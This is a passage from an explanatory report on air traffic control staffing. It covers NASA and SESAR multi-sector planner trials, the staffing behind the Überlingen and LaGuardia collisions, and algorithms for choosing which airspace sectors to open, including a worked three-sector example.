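| Traffic manager | 45 minutes or more | The whole center |

The last three rows follow the division of work in NASA's 2009 simulation. The periods overlap, so the flow planner and the traffic manager must agree on who handles a problem 50 minutes ahead. Europe uses a wider window. The *Final Project Report* of SESAR's project on traffic complexity describes work that can begin three hours before aircraft enter a sector and ends 20 minutes before.

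### Whose agreement each change needs

Suppose at 09:00 the computer forecasts 21 aircraft in East High at 09:40, three more than the sector's limit. The flow planner selects 09:40 on a graph of the sector's load, and the screen highlights the flights responsible. The planner picks three of them and tries out changes. Before anyone contacts an aircraft, a table shows how the changes would affect the peak load in every sector involved.

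Flights A and B are in another area to the west, and the planner wants to send them through a third area to the south. Flight C is about to take off from an airport under West Low. The planner wants it to stay at 28,000 feet, inside East Low, until it has passed beneath East High.

The planner first discusses the problem with the supervisor responsible for East High. The agreements needed after that depend on the change. The table follows the procedures from NASA's simulations.

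| Flight | Change | Supervisors who agree | Who sends the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Turns south in 12 minutes | Western area and southern area | The executive controller now handling it, after checking it |
| B | Turns south in 33 minutes | Western area and southern area | The planner, directly by data link |
| C | Stays at 28,000 feet | East High's own area, which includes East Low and West Low | West Low's executive controller, after checking it |

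The western supervisor has to confirm that the controllers there have time to carry out the plan, and the southern supervisor has to accept two more aircraft. Flight B is different because, in the simulations, the planner could skip the controller if a change would take effect at least 30 minutes later and the aircraft had a data link. NASA's researchers called this a simplification and left the exact rule for real operations open.

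Three supervisors and two executive controllers therefore have to agree before three aircraft can be taken out of one sector, and the crews have to accept their new instructions. East High's controllers do not have to do anything. If flight A's controller refuses because the turn would create a conflict, the planner has to find another flight. The supervisor could also split East High or move its boundary, if there are enough staff.

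### The 2006 comparison

Lee, Prevôt and colleagues (2006), in *An Evaluation of Two Multi-Sector Planner Concepts*, tested a shared planner and a flow planner for the FAA. In the "Multi-D" arrangement, the shared planner did the work of a data-side controller for several radar controllers, much like the planner in Europe's 1P-2T team. In the "area flow" arrangement, the flow planner balanced traffic among the sectors and coordinated with the flow planners of neighboring areas.

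A different five-person team tested each arrangement in a separate week of simulation. Each team also worked without a multi-sector planner, using ordinary pairs of radar and data-side controllers with advanced planning tools. The researchers compared workload, safety, efficiency and coordination.

Both arrangements were feasible, and neither appeared to harm safety or efficiency. The workload ratings supported having one planner cover several sectors, with work spread better across the team. Both planners passed much of their rerouting to controllers in upstream sectors, because the changes had to happen well before aircraft reached the test sectors.

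According to the later NASA reports, the results favored the flow planner, who gave the sectors satisfactory support. The upstream rerouting is the likelier reason, since safety and efficiency can't have decided the matter. A shared data-side controller who spends much of the day asking distant sectors to move aircraft is already doing a flow planner's work, but in a job designed around helping particular radar controllers. The comparison was also weak, because different teams tested the two arrangements and some of the differences may have come from the people. Lee and colleagues left open whether upstream controllers would accept so many requests in practice.

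### The 2009 simulation

In *A Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Multi-Sector Planning Operations*, Smith, Lee and colleagues examined whether flow planning needs a new position by comparing two teams. In one, a traffic manager and an area supervisor did the planning alongside their usual work. The other had the same people plus four dedicated flow planners, two of whom covered the test sectors. In both teams, everyone with a planning role had the new tools.

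The test area was seven high-altitude sectors in the eastern part of Kansas City Center. The simulation also covered part of Memphis Center, and it included 18 control and management positions and more than 1,200 aircraft. Four of the eight scenarios had one and a half times the normal traffic, and the other four had normal traffic and moving storms. The researchers designed every scenario to be unworkable unless somebody changed the traffic upstream. Each team worked each scenario once, for 75 minutes. The researchers also ran every scenario with nobody controlling the traffic, to see how bad the problem would get.

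The tools let planners forecast each sector's load minute by minute and test new routes for several aircraft at once. Planners could also replace the aircraft count with a complexity value that accounted for conflicts, storms, climbing and descending aircraft, and the size and shape of the sector. In *Multi Sector Planning Tools for Trajectory-Based Operations*, Prevot, Mainini and Brasil report that the flow planners rated this value among the most useful of 68 functions, and the data link to aircraft as the most useful.

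The next table shows the forecast overload in the four heavy-traffic scenarios. Every minute, the computer counted how many aircraft over its limit each sector was forecast to have at several future times. An excess of one aircraft that lasts five minutes therefore counts five times.

| Forecast for | Nobody controlling | Existing staff | With flow planners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 minutes ahead | 35 | 29 | 12 |
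| 45 minutes ahead | 92 | 63 | 47 |
| 30 minutes ahead | 232 | 161 | 92 |
| 15 minutes ahead | 308 | 116 | 48 |
| 1 minute ahead | 352 | 111 | 45 |

One minute ahead, the existing staff had removed 68 percent of the overload, and the team with flow planners had removed 87 percent. Most of the improvement therefore needed no new position. It is harder to say how much of it came from the tools, because the sector controllers' ordinary work must account for part of the drop. A run with the existing staff and their everyday tools would have separated the two effects, but the study didn't include one.

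### What the extra planners added

| Measure | Existing staff | With flow planners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controllers' workload rating, from 1 to 6 | 3.09 | 2.82 |
| Predicted conflicts per run, heavy traffic | 119 | 103 |
| Predicted conflicts per run, storms | 68 | 57 |
| Rerouted aircraft that still flew into a storm | 81 of 298 | 51 of 289 |
| Extra distance per affected flight, heavy traffic | 3.5 nautical miles | 3.9 nautical miles |
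| Extra distance per affected flight, storms | 27.3 nautical miles | 25.2 nautical miles |
| Two-person planning calls per run | 34.5 | 92.1 |

The differences in workload and storm avoidance were statistically significant. The differences in conflicts narrowly missed significance, with only four scenarios of each type, and the differences in distance could easily have arisen by chance. Smith and colleagues call the benefits modest. That is fair for workload, which was moderate with either team, but it understates the effect on overload, which fell by more than half when the flow planners joined.

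Flow planners helped where the researchers expected them to. In the storm scenarios, reroutes that began at a planning desk rose from 129 to 165, while those that sector controllers had to issue fell from 396 to 323. Without flow planners, the traffic manager had to cover everything from 30 minutes onward and made no significant difference to the overload forecast 60 minutes ahead. With flow planners handling the nearer problems, the overload forecast 60 minutes ahead fell by about two thirds.

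The arrangement required more coordination. Calls became shorter, averaging 36 seconds instead of 48, but there were so many more that total calling time roughly doubled, from about 28 minutes per run to 55. The Kansas City traffic manager spent about 40 percent of the time on calls. Part of this was due to the experiment's design, which deliberately kept the planners apart from everyone else. Seating them beside the traffic manager would have removed many of the calls.

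Controllers said they cared less about who had planned a reroute than about whether it was sensible, but they wanted to know the reason for it. They suggested adding a one-word reason to each request, such as "traffic". Some participants wanted the planner to sit in the traffic management unit, for a wider view. Others preferred the control room floor, where the planner can easily see who is busy and talk to controllers without going through the supervisor.

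### The function without the position

Adding flow planners in 2009 created a new job and put four more people on the team. The 2011 report on mixed equipment credits the improvement to the larger team, which could spread the work better, and not to the new position. That is plausible, but the experiment could not prove it because both changed at once. A fair test would have given the existing traffic management unit the same number of extra people.

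The participants reached a similar view. They liked the tools and wanted someone to do the planning, but saw no need for a separate position. NASA's researchers then began treating multi-sector planning as a function that existing staff could perform when needed, rather than as a job, and renamed it "flow-based trajectory management".

They tested this version in May 2010. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Flow-Based Trajectory Management in Mixed Equipage Airspace*, Smith, Prevot and colleagues (2011) describe eight one-hour runs with four high-altitude sectors, storms and heavy traffic. In the 2009 runs every aircraft had a data link, but by 2010 it looked as though airlines would take longer to install the equipment, so only 10, 50 or 90 percent of aircraft had one in the new runs. Controllers had to speak to the rest by radio, so each sector had a radar associate to help.

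Aircraft without a data link take more of a controller's time, so the researchers told planners to move them out of busy sectors first. The scripts sent equal numbers of equipped and unequipped aircraft through the test sectors, but after the planners' changes, equipped aircraft made 1,938 passages and unequipped aircraft 1,688. Across the whole simulation, the average route grew by 0.7 nautical miles for equipped aircraft and 1.9 for unequipped aircraft.

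Sectors also handled more traffic, with lower workload for their controllers, when more aircraft were equipped. The fall in workload is more informative than the rise in traffic, which is partly a result of the complexity value. That value gave unequipped aircraft more weight, so planners diverted more flights when many aircraft were unequipped. An even mix of equipped and unequipped aircraft caused the most frustration and confusion, and the two controllers of a sector most often worked on rerouting the same aircraft under that mix.

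The 2010 study also partly answers the question left open in 2006. Receivers accepted 1,574 of 1,595 requests to change a flight, but most requests went to the surrounding airspace, where retired controllers working for the researchers played the neighbors. Planners sent only 63 to the test sectors, where controllers accepted at least 61. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how a neighboring center would respond under strain.

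Two participants had worked as dedicated flow planners in 2009 and did the same work as traffic managers in 2010. Both preferred the 2010 arrangement. They found less confusion and less duplicated effort, which they attributed to clearer responsibilities and to a supervisory traffic manager who divided up the work and handled the coordination. Dividing the work by altitude seemed to cause the least overlap. They also noted that the 2010 group was smaller, which would make coordination easier however the roles were defined.

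The function still required extra people when it was given to existing staff. In 2009 the team without flow planners had one traffic manager for the whole of Kansas City Center. The 2010 simulation dropped the separate position but had three people in the traffic management unit, even though it had four test sectors instead of seven.

Area supervisors had the planning tools too, but traffic managers sent more than 13 times as many requests. Smith and colleagues saw that when a supervisor worked on a reroute, he monitored his controllers' workload less closely. Unfamiliar tools may have contributed to this. A facility that adds flow planning to someone's duties has to decide what that person will stop doing while planning.

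### Why the United States did not create the position

The FAA doesn't seem to have published a decision on a permanent flow planner, but NASA's reports give several reasons against one. The measured benefits looked too small to justify the overhead of a new position. Flow problems come and go, so the work does not fill a whole shift. Existing staff could do it satisfactorily, and each facility could fit it into its own way of working. A separate planner also gave everyone one more person to coordinate with.

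The point about shifts is probably the strongest for a short-staffed center, because a dedicated flow planner would be idle on a calm day, while a traffic manager has other work. The point is weaker on a day of widespread storms, when the traffic manager's other duties grow along with the flow planning. The 2009 results suggest that distant problems then get less attention. A center could deal with this by bringing in another traffic manager for the day, without creating a new position.

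### The Extended ATC Planner

DSNA, France's air traffic control provider, developed its own version, the Extended ATC Planner, within SESAR. Like the American flow planner, it fills the gap between traffic managers and sector teams. The planner looks for "hotspots", places where traffic will become too heavy or too complex, and proposes changes to particular flights. The planner then coordinates the changes with the sectors and checks whether they happen. The planner's screen shows predicted flight paths up to two hours ahead.

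DSNA tested the idea with real traffic at its Reims center from June 16 to 21, 2015, according to ATC Network's *The Extended ATC Planner (EAP)*. An electronic link connected the planner's desk to the controllers' workstations. Under the older paper method, a flow manager stood beside controllers and waited for an answer. With the link, controllers could reply when they had time, and they reported a lower workload. The link also avoided routing everything through a supervisor, which participants in the 2009 NASA simulation had called a potential bottleneck.

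SESAR's *Final Project Report* on en route teams says the planner made small, targeted changes more accurate and reduced the need for broad restrictions that delay many flights. It also mentions slightly fewer total controller hours. These findings come from live trials, in which weather and staffing also varied. The workload finding compares an electronic system with paper, so the benefit could come mostly from the electronic link rather than from having a separate planner.

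A simulation in Toulouse at the end of 2015 tested the planner in airspace where airlines choose their own routes, so conflicts can appear in more places than with fixed routes, including close to sector boundaries. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking (2016), the planner was meant to simplify traffic before it reached a sector, without disturbing the controllers. The early results reported there concern the conflict detection and coordination tools in the same exercise, and don't show what the planner contributed.

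The French idea went further than the American one. DSNA (2019) reports that a basic version was in service at Reims, Bordeaux and Brest by March 2019, and that Paris and Marseille were introducing it. In 2015 DSNA had presented the planner as a new role, but in 2019 it described an automation tool and a set of procedures. France, too, seems to have put more weight on the function than on a separate position.

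SESAR has since made the role part of a broader project that links local traffic management with sector planning. The people working in it would compare changes to flights with changes to the airspace and choose whichever works better. In 2024 the eATM Portal's *Digital integrated network management and ATC planning* still listed the project as in development.

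## When one person works several positions

Combining positions makes one person responsible for all the duties of two or more positions, each of which could have its own controller. This is a bigger change than giving a traffic manager flow planning, which adds a task but leaves the manager with one desk and one view of the traffic.

### Merged sectors, merged duties and covering

En route centers mostly merge sectors. One controller takes over two or more blocks of airspace, usually with all the aircraft on one screen. Each block involves the same kind of work, so the controller does more of it over a larger area.

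Towers mostly merge duties. A local controller handles the runways and the aircraft landing and taking off. A ground controller handles aircraft and vehicles on the taxiways, and a clearance delivery controller gives crews their departure clearances. These jobs differ in kind, use separate frequencies and involve looking at different parts of the airport. An en route controller working without a planner also has merged duties.

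Both arrangements normally begin with a supervisor's decision and a briefing, but covering often begins without either. A controller starts doing part of a colleague's job because the colleague is present but busy with something else. Nobody has judged whether one person can handle the combined work, and anyone counting staff still sees two controllers. Tasić's situation at Zagreb was similar, except that his colleague had left the room.

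### The case for combining

Merging quiet sectors saves a lot of work. Suppose the example sector from the workload equation is cut in half across the flow of traffic, with three aircraft in each half. With the 2007 values, two controllers working one half each would be busy 23 percent of the time. One controller working both halves as one sector would be busy 27 percent of the time, because each aircraft enters one sector instead of two and there is only one set of background tasks. The other controller can rest, train or relieve a colleague.

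Merging the two halves also removes the boundary between them and any misunderstandings that could arise there, because one controller knows about all the traffic.

This reasoning assumes that traffic stays light, or that somebody splits the position in time when it doesn't. It also assumes that a controller who has all the information will notice what matters in it. Two accidents tested these assumptions.

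### Überlingen, July 1, 2002

A Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The control center in Zurich was responsible for that airspace. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, describes the center's night shift in detail.

Zurich had once rostered three controllers at night, so that two could work while the third took a break. In quiet hours the breaks grew long. When a staff shortage reduced the roster to two, controllers kept taking long breaks, which left one of them working alone for much of the night. The arrangement was unofficial, but managers knew about it and tolerated it for years.

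That night the second controller went to rest at about 21:15 UTC, in a lounge out of calling distance. Neither controller knew that a delayed Airbus A320 was on its way to Friedrichshafen, a regional airport whose approaches Zurich also handled. The remaining controller was already executive, planner and supervisor for all of Zurich's airspace. To handle the A320, he also had to work as approach controller, a role that called for undivided attention under the center's manual. He did this at a second workstation, with its own frequency and a different map scale, and had to move between the two workstations to speak to everyone.

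Meanwhile, technicians were changing the layout of the center's sectors. Their work put the radar into a fallback mode without automatic labels for new aircraft or the visual conflict alert. The controller knew that he had to keep aircraft seven nautical miles apart instead of five, but nobody had told him that the alert was off. The technicians had also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighboring centers, and the backup telephone system had a fault. He tried several times to call Friedrichshafen about the A320 but couldn't get through.

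The Tupolev was at 36,000 feet when its crew called him at 21:30:11. The 757 had reached the same altitude 21 seconds earlier. The two aircraft were 64 nautical miles apart on crossing paths. According to the BFU, an instruction to descend, given by 21:33:49, would have kept them properly separated. He gave it one minute after that. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, had seen the danger on their own alert system and tried eleven times to telephone him.

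Seven seconds after the controller began his instruction, the aircraft's collision avoidance systems issued a command to climb to the Tupolev's crew and a command to descend to the 757's crew. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller's instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended. The controller saw the Tupolev going down, thought he had solved the problem, and turned back to the A320, whose crew was calling. That call overlapped with the 757 crew's report that they were descending, and he missed the report. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32.

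He had three aircraft, which the workload equation would put at a workload of about 17 percent in the example sector. The equation does not account for failed telephone calls or a second workstation. The BFU even thought that on an ordinary night, a lone controller at Zurich was more likely to lose track of the traffic from having too little to do than from having too much.

Merging the sectors had worked as intended in one respect, because one person was responsible for both aircraft and both crews were on the same frequency. But having all the information in one place did not help while he was looking elsewhere. A second controller would probably have noticed the conflict. It didn't stand out on the paper flight strips, but for more than four minutes anyone comparing altitudes on the radar could have seen it.

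Staffing was only part of the cause. The BFU says the immediate causes were that controllers noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew descended against the instruction of their collision avoidance system. It identifies the underlying causes as inconsistent international rules on such systems and management's failure to keep every open workstation staffed at night. The visual alert alone would have given about two and a half minutes' warning, enough time to prevent the collision with a simple instruction.

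### LaGuardia, March 22, 2026

At 23:37 on a rainy Sunday, an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died, and six people were seriously injured. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the sequence of events but gives no probable cause.

Two controllers were on duty in the tower, as the midnight shift schedule required. Each was qualified on every position and had about 18 years' experience or more. One was the local controller, and the other was both ground controller and controller-in-charge. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the controller-in-charge was also handling clearance delivery (Michigan Public, 2026).

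The shift therefore began with duties already combined, and an emergency then led one controller to cover for another. The controller-in-charge had been dealing with an airplane that had abandoned two takeoffs, followed by an emergency near Terminal B, which meant talking to the crew, the ramp staff and the fire service. The local controller took over the ground frequency and gave instructions on both frequencies. Two days after the accident, Homendy said that the NTSB had conflicting information about which of the two was serving as ground controller.

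Six fire and rescue vehicles and a police car set out for the terminal and had to cross runway 4. The next table gives the jet's distance from the crossing.

| Time | Jet | Trucks and tower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23:35:07 | On approach, about 5 miles from landing | Local controller clears the jet to land |
| 23:35:47 | 3.7 nautical miles away | Another transmission blocks the trucks' first call |
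| 23:36:44 | 1.5 nautical miles away | Local controller asks which vehicle needs to cross |
| 23:36:51 | 1.2 nautical miles away | Red warning lights come on at the crossing |
| 23:37:04 | 4,400 feet away, 130 feet high | Local controller clears the trucks to cross |
| 23:37:12 | 2,550 feet away, 30 feet high | Local controller instructs another airplane, then tells the lead truck to stop |
| 23:37:20 | On the runway, braking | Local controller tells the truck to stop again, just over 100 feet from the runway |
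| 23:37:24 | Collision, at about 100 mph | |

The same person had cleared the jet to land and, two minutes later, sent the trucks across in front of it. This was an ordinary missed conflict, the kind that a second person with time to look might catch. It was not hidden by a sector boundary or divided responsibility.

A separate ground controller might have helped. The local controller is responsible for the runways, so the ground controller would have had to ask before sending anyone across, which would have given the local controller a reason to check for landing traffic. But a busy controller can answer a colleague's question badly, as happened in the conversation between the two sectors at Zagreb.

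Several other defenses failed that night. None of the seven vehicles had a transponder, and they stood so close together that the airport's surface radar system showed only two targets. The system could not match the lead truck's path with the jet's, so it did not alert the controllers. FOD News, a trade site, reports that federal regulators had flagged this surveillance gap a year earlier.

The red lights did work. They came on 13 seconds before the clearance, while the lead truck was standing still, and stayed on until about three seconds before the collision, but the truck drove through them. One of its crew heard "stop stop stop" on the radio but didn't know who it was for until a later call named the truck. Newsday (2026) also mentions unusually heavy traffic that night.

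### The controllers who had gone home

In August 2026 the FAA determined that two other controllers had left work an hour early on the night of the accident, according to ABC7 New York's *2 air traffic controllers left early* (2026). The FAA then moved to fire both, Ryan reported in *FAA Moves To Fire LaGuardia Controllers* (2026).

This may be consistent with the NTSB's statement that staffing matched the schedule, which concerns the midnight shift. The two who left may have belonged to the evening shift. The controllers on duty had taken their positions 51 and 42 minutes before the collision, which would fit a shift change shortly before 23:00.

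The early departures affected staffing at 23:37 only if the two were due to work past then. If so, one of them could have taken the ground frequency or dealt with the emergency.

*What to know about FAA moves to fire two controllers* (Larson, Robbins and Rose, 2026) reports that controllers call leaving early the "early shove", and that the case has started a wider argument about the practice. Veteran controllers described it as common in *FAA Fires Two LaGuardia Controllers For Leaving Work Early Before Fatal Crash* (King, 2026). Supervisors let overworked staff go home early as a reward. The dismissals are also part of a wider federal investigation into timecard fraud, according to *Air traffic controllers allegedly left work early before deadly crash, face firing* (Human Resources Director, 2026).

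The practice is understandable, because tired people benefit from an extra hour of rest and a quiet tower seems not to need them. But it leaves the tower without reserve staff, much as the long break did at Zurich. If supervisors have been allowing it, firing two controllers will change little unless the FAA also makes clear how many people have to stay.

### When the work grows and a colleague disappears

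Suppose two controllers in a tower are each busy 30 percent of the time at night. If one leaves, the other can do both jobs and be busy 60 percent of the time, well below the 80 percent limit. The tower therefore has one more controller than it needs for average traffic.

Suppose an emergency occupies one of them completely. It also creates extra radio work, because fire trucks have to cross runways and other aircraft need new instructions. If that work takes another 25 percent of a controller's time, the one still handling traffic is busy 85 percent of the time instead of 60, with more interruptions than usual and nobody free to notice a mistake.

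Suppose one controller is unavailable 5 percent of the time and the workload is unusually high 5 percent of the time. If the two are unrelated, they will coincide 0.25 percent of the time, or about seven hours in a year of eight-hour night shifts. If the same events cause both, they will coincide the full 5 percent of the time, or 146 hours. The real figure will lie somewhere between, but anyone who plans staffing around average traffic is effectively assuming that the second person will be free when needed.

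LaGuardia fits this pattern closely. The emergency took the controller-in-charge, the only person whose job included noticing that the tower was overloaded, away from the ground frequency. It also sent seven vehicles to the edge of an active runway.

Überlingen fits less closely, because the second controller had gone to rest before anything unusual happened. But there too, separate problems coincided. The remaining controller turned away from his main screen to deal with the A320. The maintenance work made this take longer and also left him without the alert that could have drawn him back. He was also the acting supervisor, so he would have had to recognize for himself that he needed help. The BFU notes that he might have hesitated to wake his colleague.

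Calling someone back also takes time. At LaGuardia, the collision happened less than six minutes after the emergency was declared. In that time, a colleague on a break elsewhere in the building would have had to answer the phone, reach the tower and learn the situation. A reserve controller is most useful when already in the room and following the traffic.

### Why facilities combine positions anyway

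Controllers work combined positions every night, almost always without an accident. Two disasters 24 years apart can't show how dangerous the practice is, because investigators examine staffing only after accidents and nobody has counted the uneventful hours for comparison. The same limitation applies to the 2025 collision near Washington National Airport, where the NTSB's *ATC Human Performance Presentation* (2026) found that combining the local and helicopter positions increased the controller's workload and reduced situational awareness.

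A clean record at one facility is also weak evidence of safety. Five years without an accident is about 1,826 nights. With 95 percent confidence, that rules out only accident rates higher than about one in 600 nights, and a rate just below that would still be far too high. Near misses give earlier warning, and Zurich had two serious ones while controllers were working sectors alone under the center's daytime procedure. In May 2001, the controller who would later be on duty the night of the Überlingen collision let two aircraft get too close while working alone. The center defended its daytime procedure as common practice internationally, but it had not objectively assessed the risk.

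A minimum staffing rule that puts one more controller on every eight-hour night shift adds 2,920 hours of work a year. If a controller works about 1,600 hours a year, a facility needs nearly two more people to cover those hours. A facility that can't hire them has to take them from the day shift, when there is more traffic, or ask its existing staff to work more nights. The extra person will often have little to do, which makes long breaks tempting again.

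Requiring a minimum number of controllers on the roster may not solve the problem. Zurich had two controllers on its roster and LaGuardia had two in its tower, but in each case only one was handling traffic. Requiring two people to be available for traffic, with someone else to cover breaks and emergencies, would be more effective, but it needs at least three people.

Where a third person is too expensive, the two controllers on duty can reduce the work instead. As soon as one becomes occupied, the other can space arrivals further apart, delay departures and stop all but the most urgent runway crossings. Even an urgent crossing can often wait briefly. At LaGuardia the jet reached the crossing 20 seconds after the controller cleared the trucks, so holding them for half a minute would have let it pass. Reducing the work causes little disruption on most nights, but controllers must agree beforehand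 what they will stop doing, because an overloaded controller will struggle to decide that in the moment.

### Rules on when positions may be combined

US rules deal more with how to combine positions than with when to combine them. The FAA leaves that decision to the supervisor or controller-in-charge. None of its provisions described earlier sets a number of aircraft or a kind of event that requires a combined position to be split again. The rule on acknowledgments after midnight is meant to catch a lone controller who has stopped responding and doesn't address excessive workload.

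Local schedules therefore matter a great deal. Homendy said it is standard practice for two controllers to do the work of several on midnight shifts, but questioned whether that made sense at an airport as busy as LaGuardia.

Zurich's 2002 rules set more specific conditions, allowing one controller to run an en route sector during the day when traffic was light. The BFU compared these rules with the situation on the night of the accident.

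| Condition for working alone by day | Night of July 1, 2002 |
| --- | --- |
| Radar, communication and flight plan systems work properly | Radar in fallback mode, main telephone lines off, backup faulty |
| The visual conflict alert works | Alert off, and the controller unaware of it |
| A supervisor checks the traffic frequently | The controller was acting as supervisor |
| The controller can get help from a supervisor or a neighboring sector | No other sector open, second controller resting elsewhere |
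| An assistant is at the sector | One assistant present, not qualified to control traffic |

These conditions are sensible because most of them concern the equipment and help available to the controller rather than a count of aircraft. But the center didn't apply them at night. The night shift had no written rules beyond the roster, so controllers had the least protection when help was furthest away.

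In 2003 the BFU recommended that the Swiss regulator require at least two controllers on active duty in Zurich at all times, one as executive and one as planner. It also wanted extra staff to cover breaks and another controller for approaches to the regional airports, unless Zurich's approach unit took over that work. The center could still merge all its en route sectors into one at night, but one person could no longer do every job in it.

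## How facilities decide which sectors to open

US rules leave the decision to combine or split positions largely to the supervisor, who has to make it before the traffic arrives. The supervisor has to match the number of controllers to the number of aircraft and also choose how to divide the airspace, since four controllers can divide it in several ways. Every change takes some of the controllers' attention away from the traffic.

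### Elementary sectors, configurations and opening schemes

An elementary sector is the smallest block of airspace that a center opens as a sector. A configuration groups neighboring elementary sectors into open sectors, with each elementary sector in exactly one open sector. The opening scheme is the day's timetable of configurations. Flener and Pearson's *Automatic Airspace Sectorisation* (2013) distinguishes drawing up this timetable from sectorization, which means designing the sectors themselves.

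The number of possible configurations grows quickly with the number of sectors. *Advisory Algorithm for Scheduling Open Sectors, Operating Positions, and Workstations*, by Bloem, Drew and colleagues, reports that Area 4 of Cleveland Center has five sectors and 16 usable ways to combine them. Counting the choice of workstations and of one or two controllers per sector raises this to 173. The center at Reims in France has 21 elementary sectors, and its controllers use 79 sectors, counting combined ones. In *Towards an Operational Sectorisation based on Deterministic and Stochastic Partitioning Algorithms*, Bedouet, Dubot and Basora counted 180,315 ways to cover the center's airspace with sectors from those 79. The same method gave about 190 million for Brest.

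Supervisors use very few of these. In 2016, Bedouet and colleagues reported that most centers still relied on experts to compare expected traffic with sector capacities and pick from a small set of predefined configurations.

### What the supervisor considers

US supervisors look about two hours ahead, because traffic forecasts become too uncertain beyond that. According to Lee and colleagues, a supervisor scans each sector's forecast load and the staff schedule, notices a problem, judges how serious it is, and then plans a change. When NASA studied the task in the early 2010s, supervisors had no tool for planning these changes. They were also so busy that the researchers expected them to use such a tool for no more than three or four minutes at a time.

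Some configurations are impossible for reasons unrelated to traffic. A combined sector may be too large to show clearly on one screen, or one radio frequency may not reach all of it. A supervisor may also have to keep a sector open for an hour because a trainee is learning to work it.

### Adding a second controller or splitting the sector

When one more controller becomes available, the supervisor can add that person to a busy sector or split the sector and give each controller half. Bloem and colleagues turned this choice into a calculation. They measure a sector's load as the number of aircraft divided by its Monitor Alert limit. One controller should have a load between 30 and 65 percent, and a pair between 50 and 90 percent. Loads outside these ranges are penalized, because bored controllers lose focus and busy ones miss things, and the penalty rises faster the further the load is from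 the range. These values are based partly on a survey sent to nine experts, only five of whom replied.

Changes also add penalty points. Assigning a second controller adds 0.45 points plus 0.6 for each aircraft in the sector. Splitting adds 1 point for each new sector, 2 for each aircraft that moves to another workstation, and 0.5 for each that stays behind.

Cleveland's sectors 47 and 49 have alert limits of 15 and 19 aircraft, and when they are combined the limit is still 19. The next table applies the default values to steady traffic split evenly between them.

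| | One controller, one sector | Two controllers, one sector | Two sectors, one controller each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 aircraft: load cost per minute | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 aircraft: cost of the change | – | 10 | 22 |
| 20 aircraft: load cost per minute | 7.2 | 2.3 | 0.01 |
| 20 aircraft: cost of the change | – | 12 | 27 |

With 16 aircraft, splitting the sector or adding a second controller would bring the load into range, and adding a controller is better because it is less disruptive. With 20, even two controllers working the sector together have too much traffic. The algorithm multiplies the penalty for a change by five before adding it to the load penalty, so splitting has the lower total once the traffic lasts more than about half an hour.

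The factor of five came from comparing the algorithm's schedules with what Cleveland's supervisors did on 38 working days in late 2011. It gave the closest overall match between the two kinds of cost, though on some days no factor produced schedules close to the supervisors' choices.

Timing matters as well. Bloem and colleagues tried the algorithm on two invented traffic patterns for these sectors, with an extra controller available from 13:15. In one, the combined load would exceed 100 percent from 13:45, and the algorithm split the sector at 13:35. In the other, the load would stay lower, and the algorithm added a second controller at 13:30. Both times, it timed the change for a dip in traffic just before the rise, so that the controllers had fewer aircraft to brief each other about. Bloem and colleagues designed both patterns to have an obvious answer, so the results demonstrate the method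 but don't show that it beats a supervisor.

### The problem in mathematical form

Bloem and Gupta, in *Configuring Airspace Sectors with Approximate Dynamic Programming*, use a simpler version of the problem. Divide the planning period into K steps and choose a configuration Cₖ for each step k. The aim is to minimize

Σ [W(Cₖ, Tₖ) + β·R(Cₖ₋₁, Cₖ)], subject to |Cₖ| ≤ dₖ

Here Tₖ is the forecast traffic, W is the workload cost, and R is the cost of changing from the previous configuration. The weight β sets how much changes matter compared with workload. |Cₖ| is the number of open sectors, and dₖ is the number of positions the center can staff.

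Bloem and Gupta count only overload in W, squaring the excess for each sector whose load exceeds 90 percent of its alert limit. Their R is the number of open sectors that were not open in the previous step. They also require exactly dₖ open sectors because they think every available team should be working. The formulation here makes dₖ an upper limit, so W must also penalize sectors with too little traffic, or nothing would ever favor merging them.

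Choosing a schedule is a shortest-path problem. Each configuration at each step is like a town, and the penalties are the distances between towns. Dynamic programming finds the shortest route by starting at the last step and working backward, which avoids comparing every complete schedule.

### A worked example with three sectors

Suppose three elementary sectors, West, Middle and East, lie in a row. Only two controllers are available, so the supervisor can't open all three separately. West and East don't touch, so they can't be combined without Middle. That leaves three configurations: all three sectors combined, West alone with Middle and East combined, or East alone with West and Middle combined. The forecast covers four half-hour steps and includes a lull at 09:00.

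| Aircraft | 08:00 | 08:30 | 09:00 | 09:30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West | 8 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Middle | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| East | 5 | 9 | 5 | 9 |

In each step, an open sector costs 2 points for every aircraft above 12 and 1 point for every aircraft below 6. That gives these workload costs:

| Configuration | 08:00 | 08:30 | 09:00 | 09:30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sector | 12 | 12 | 0 | 16 |
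| West / Middle+East | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| West+Middle / East | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A supervisor who ignored the burden of changing configurations would pick the lowest entry in each column. They would open West / Middle+East, switch to West+Middle / East at 08:30, merge all the sectors at 09:00 and split them again at 09:30.

Now suppose each newly formed sector adds 1 point, so merging two sectors adds 1 and splitting one in two adds 2. The next table shows the lowest possible total from each step to the end, including that step's workload.

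| Configuration | 08:00 | 08:30 | 09:00 | 09:30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sector | 16 | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| West / Middle+East | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| West+Middle / East | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The 09:30 column shows only the workload cost, because it is the last period. At 09:00, a single sector has no workload cost, but the supervisor will have to split it at 09:30, which adds 2 points. Keeping West+Middle / East also adds 2 points, because each controller has one aircraft too few. The two choices therefore have the same total from 09:00 onward, but if two sectors are already open at 08:30, merging them adds another point.

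If West / Middle+East is already open at 08:00, the schedule with the fewest points changes to West+Middle / East at 08:30 and stays there, for a total of 4. Merging during the lull would bring the total to 5, so the second sector stays open even though one controller could easily handle all ten aircraft. If the lull lasted an hour, keeping both sectors open through it would add 4 points and merging would add 3, so the supervisor should merge them.

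### How supervisors compare with algorithms

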